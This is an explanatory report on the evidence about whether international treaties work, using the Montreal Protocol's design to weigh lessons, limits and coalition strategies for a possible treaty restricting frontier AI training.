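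Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises findings on treaties in six fields. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. The study linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which is not aimed at child labour, was associated with a fall. One possible explanation is that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them.

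Outside trade and finance, enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty body, was the only feature of a treaty's design linked to better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. That is a bad sign for the Council of Europe's convention, which relies on governments to report on themselves.

In the race model, inspections help only because a country that discovers cheating responds to it. Oversight with no response would not change the payoffs, so the finding about oversight need not conflict with the case for inspections.

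Studies also found that treaties had their largest effects around the time of signing, much smaller ones after ratification and none after they came into force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating and signing a treaty may influence governments. If so, a treaty could do some good before it binds anyone, but governments would have to keep up the pressure after signing.

The study does not prove that an AI treaty would fail. According to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, it analysed 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist, or about 0.02%. It is also hard to know what would have happened without a treaty. Governments often sign one because a problem is getting worse, so a treaty can look useless even if it slowed the deterioration. An arms treaty's effect may be a war that never happened, which is harder to measure than the effects of a tariff cut, which show up quickly in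 trade figures.

The data can also mislead. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argues in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) that organisations monitoring human rights have become stricter over time, so their reports hide real improvements. After he corrected for this, countries that had ratified human rights treaties showed more respect for human rights. Although his work came out five years before the larger study, it raises doubts about any result based on uncorrected reports.

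Averages also hide differences within a field. Böhmelt, in *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness*, found that international environmental organisations that were better at meeting their stated objectives between 2008 and 2018 were also associated with better environmental results. This link may not be causal, since an organisation may do well because its problem is easy. Kalfagianni and Young (2022), in *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, reviewed 147 articles and concluded that successful agreements need a range of tools, not only rules. The Montreal Protocol is one example.

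### How the Montreal Protocol worked

The ozone layer protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica, and researchers soon found evidence that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, were causing it. Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in nine months, and 24 countries and the European Community signed it in September 1987.

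The first version of the Montreal Protocol would only have halved the use of CFCs over about 12 years. Governments have since amended it five times to add new chemicals and adjusted it six times to speed up the cuts. Countries have phased out almost all use of nearly 100 substances, and the protocol now has 198 parties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

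Several parts of the design helped:

- Developing countries had extra time before their limits began. From 1990 a fund also paid for them to switch to other chemicals. China and India joined only after governments had agreed to create the fund.
- Members had to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so refusing to join meant losing suppliers and customers.
- Panels of experts regularly reviewed the science and the available substitutes.
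- Members could tighten the limits on a chemical already in the treaty without every parliament having to ratify the change.

A procedure for changing limits on training would be especially useful in an AI treaty. Negotiators could agree on the procedure and let a technical body recommend new numbers each year. Governments would have to accept being bound by changes they might not like, and they would be less willing to do so for a technology with military uses than for a refrigerant.

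*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, available alternatives and financial arrangements that made joining attractive. It adds that AI develops faster, involves more kinds of actors and gives countries more immediate reasons to compete.

| What helped with ozone | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|
| A few large producers | Partly. Few companies make advanced chips or frontier models, but anyone can copy a model with published weights |
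| Agreement on the science | No. Experts disagree about how likely and how severe the worst outcomes are |
| Substitutes | Only for some uses. A hospital can use a specialised model, but a company that wants the most capable general model has no alternative |
| Evidence of cheating | Partly. Large data centres are visible, but small ones are hard to find |
| A penalty for staying out | Possible, since a few countries control the supply of chips |
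| Help for poorer countries | Proposed many times, but with little money so far |
| Little military value | No |

The most important difference between restricting AI and banning ozone-depleting gases may be how easily other countries can detect cheating. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Foreign scientists could not detect a secret AI training run by sampling the air.

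Producers' interests changed too. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, resisted regulation for years but supported international limits in 1986, when it was working on substitutes it could sell. An AI company has no similar product to sell in place of a frontier model. It might still support a limit that kept its competitors from overtaking it.

Scientists estimated in 2022 that the ozone layer over Antarctica would fully recover by about 2066. NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, reports that the weather caused a greater loss of ozone in 2026 but that long-term recovery remains on track. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that recovery could take up to a decade longer because of space debris and rising emissions from chemicals used as raw materials for other products. The Montreal Protocol largely exempts those raw materials. An exemption that looks harmless when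 governments write it can therefore become a serious gap, which is a reason for caution about the exemptions for research and testing in AI law.

### Small coalitions or universal bodies?

The 2022 study gives some support for negotiating in small groups. Treaties seemed to have weaker effects when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because each government removed something it disliked. Treaties made through economic organisations such as the OECD had measurable effects, while those made through UN agencies did not. But Poirier and Hoffman call the pattern for size only suggestive. The economic organisations also deal with trade and finance, the fields in which treaties work best.

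The scholars Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater say global environmental treaties suffer from "institutional paralysis", with many meetings but little effect. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* cites the UN talks on plastics, which collapsed in August 2025 after 12 days without progress on the text.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) argues that a single central organisation would have advantages, including more political power and less duplicated work. But it warns that such a body could be slow and brittle, and that locking in a bad design might be worse than having many separate institutions. The World Internet Conference is more confident about global bodies, citing the UN's aviation and shipping agencies, which set technical standards and provide continuing oversight.

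The most successful international agreements started with a small group of countries and expanded. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began with 23 countries in 1947, and its successor, the World Trade Organization, has 166 members. The Montreal Protocol grew from 24 countries to every country in the world. In both cases, the first members agreed on rules that had some force, and others joined because they would lose trade by staying out. A small group that has nothing to offer or withhold may not attract more members.

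Aviation combines international standards with national enforcement. Nearly every country belongs to the International Civil Aviation Organization, which writes the safety standards but cannot punish an airline. The United States checks whether other governments enforce those standards, and does not let airlines from countries that fail start new routes to America. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI. An international body would certify countries whose regulation met its standards, and members would restrict trade in AI products and chips with countries that failed.

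A coalition to limit frontier models would be of little use without the United States and China, which have most of the developers and chips. An agreement between just those two would be easier to negotiate than a global treaty and would cover most of the problem at first. A universal body would be better for sharing information about incidents.

However, a two-country agreement would soon need more members. If the United States and China limited training at home, companies could look for data centres in countries such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. Those governments might ask for chips, money or a vote in return for joining, much as China and India held out for the ozone fund.
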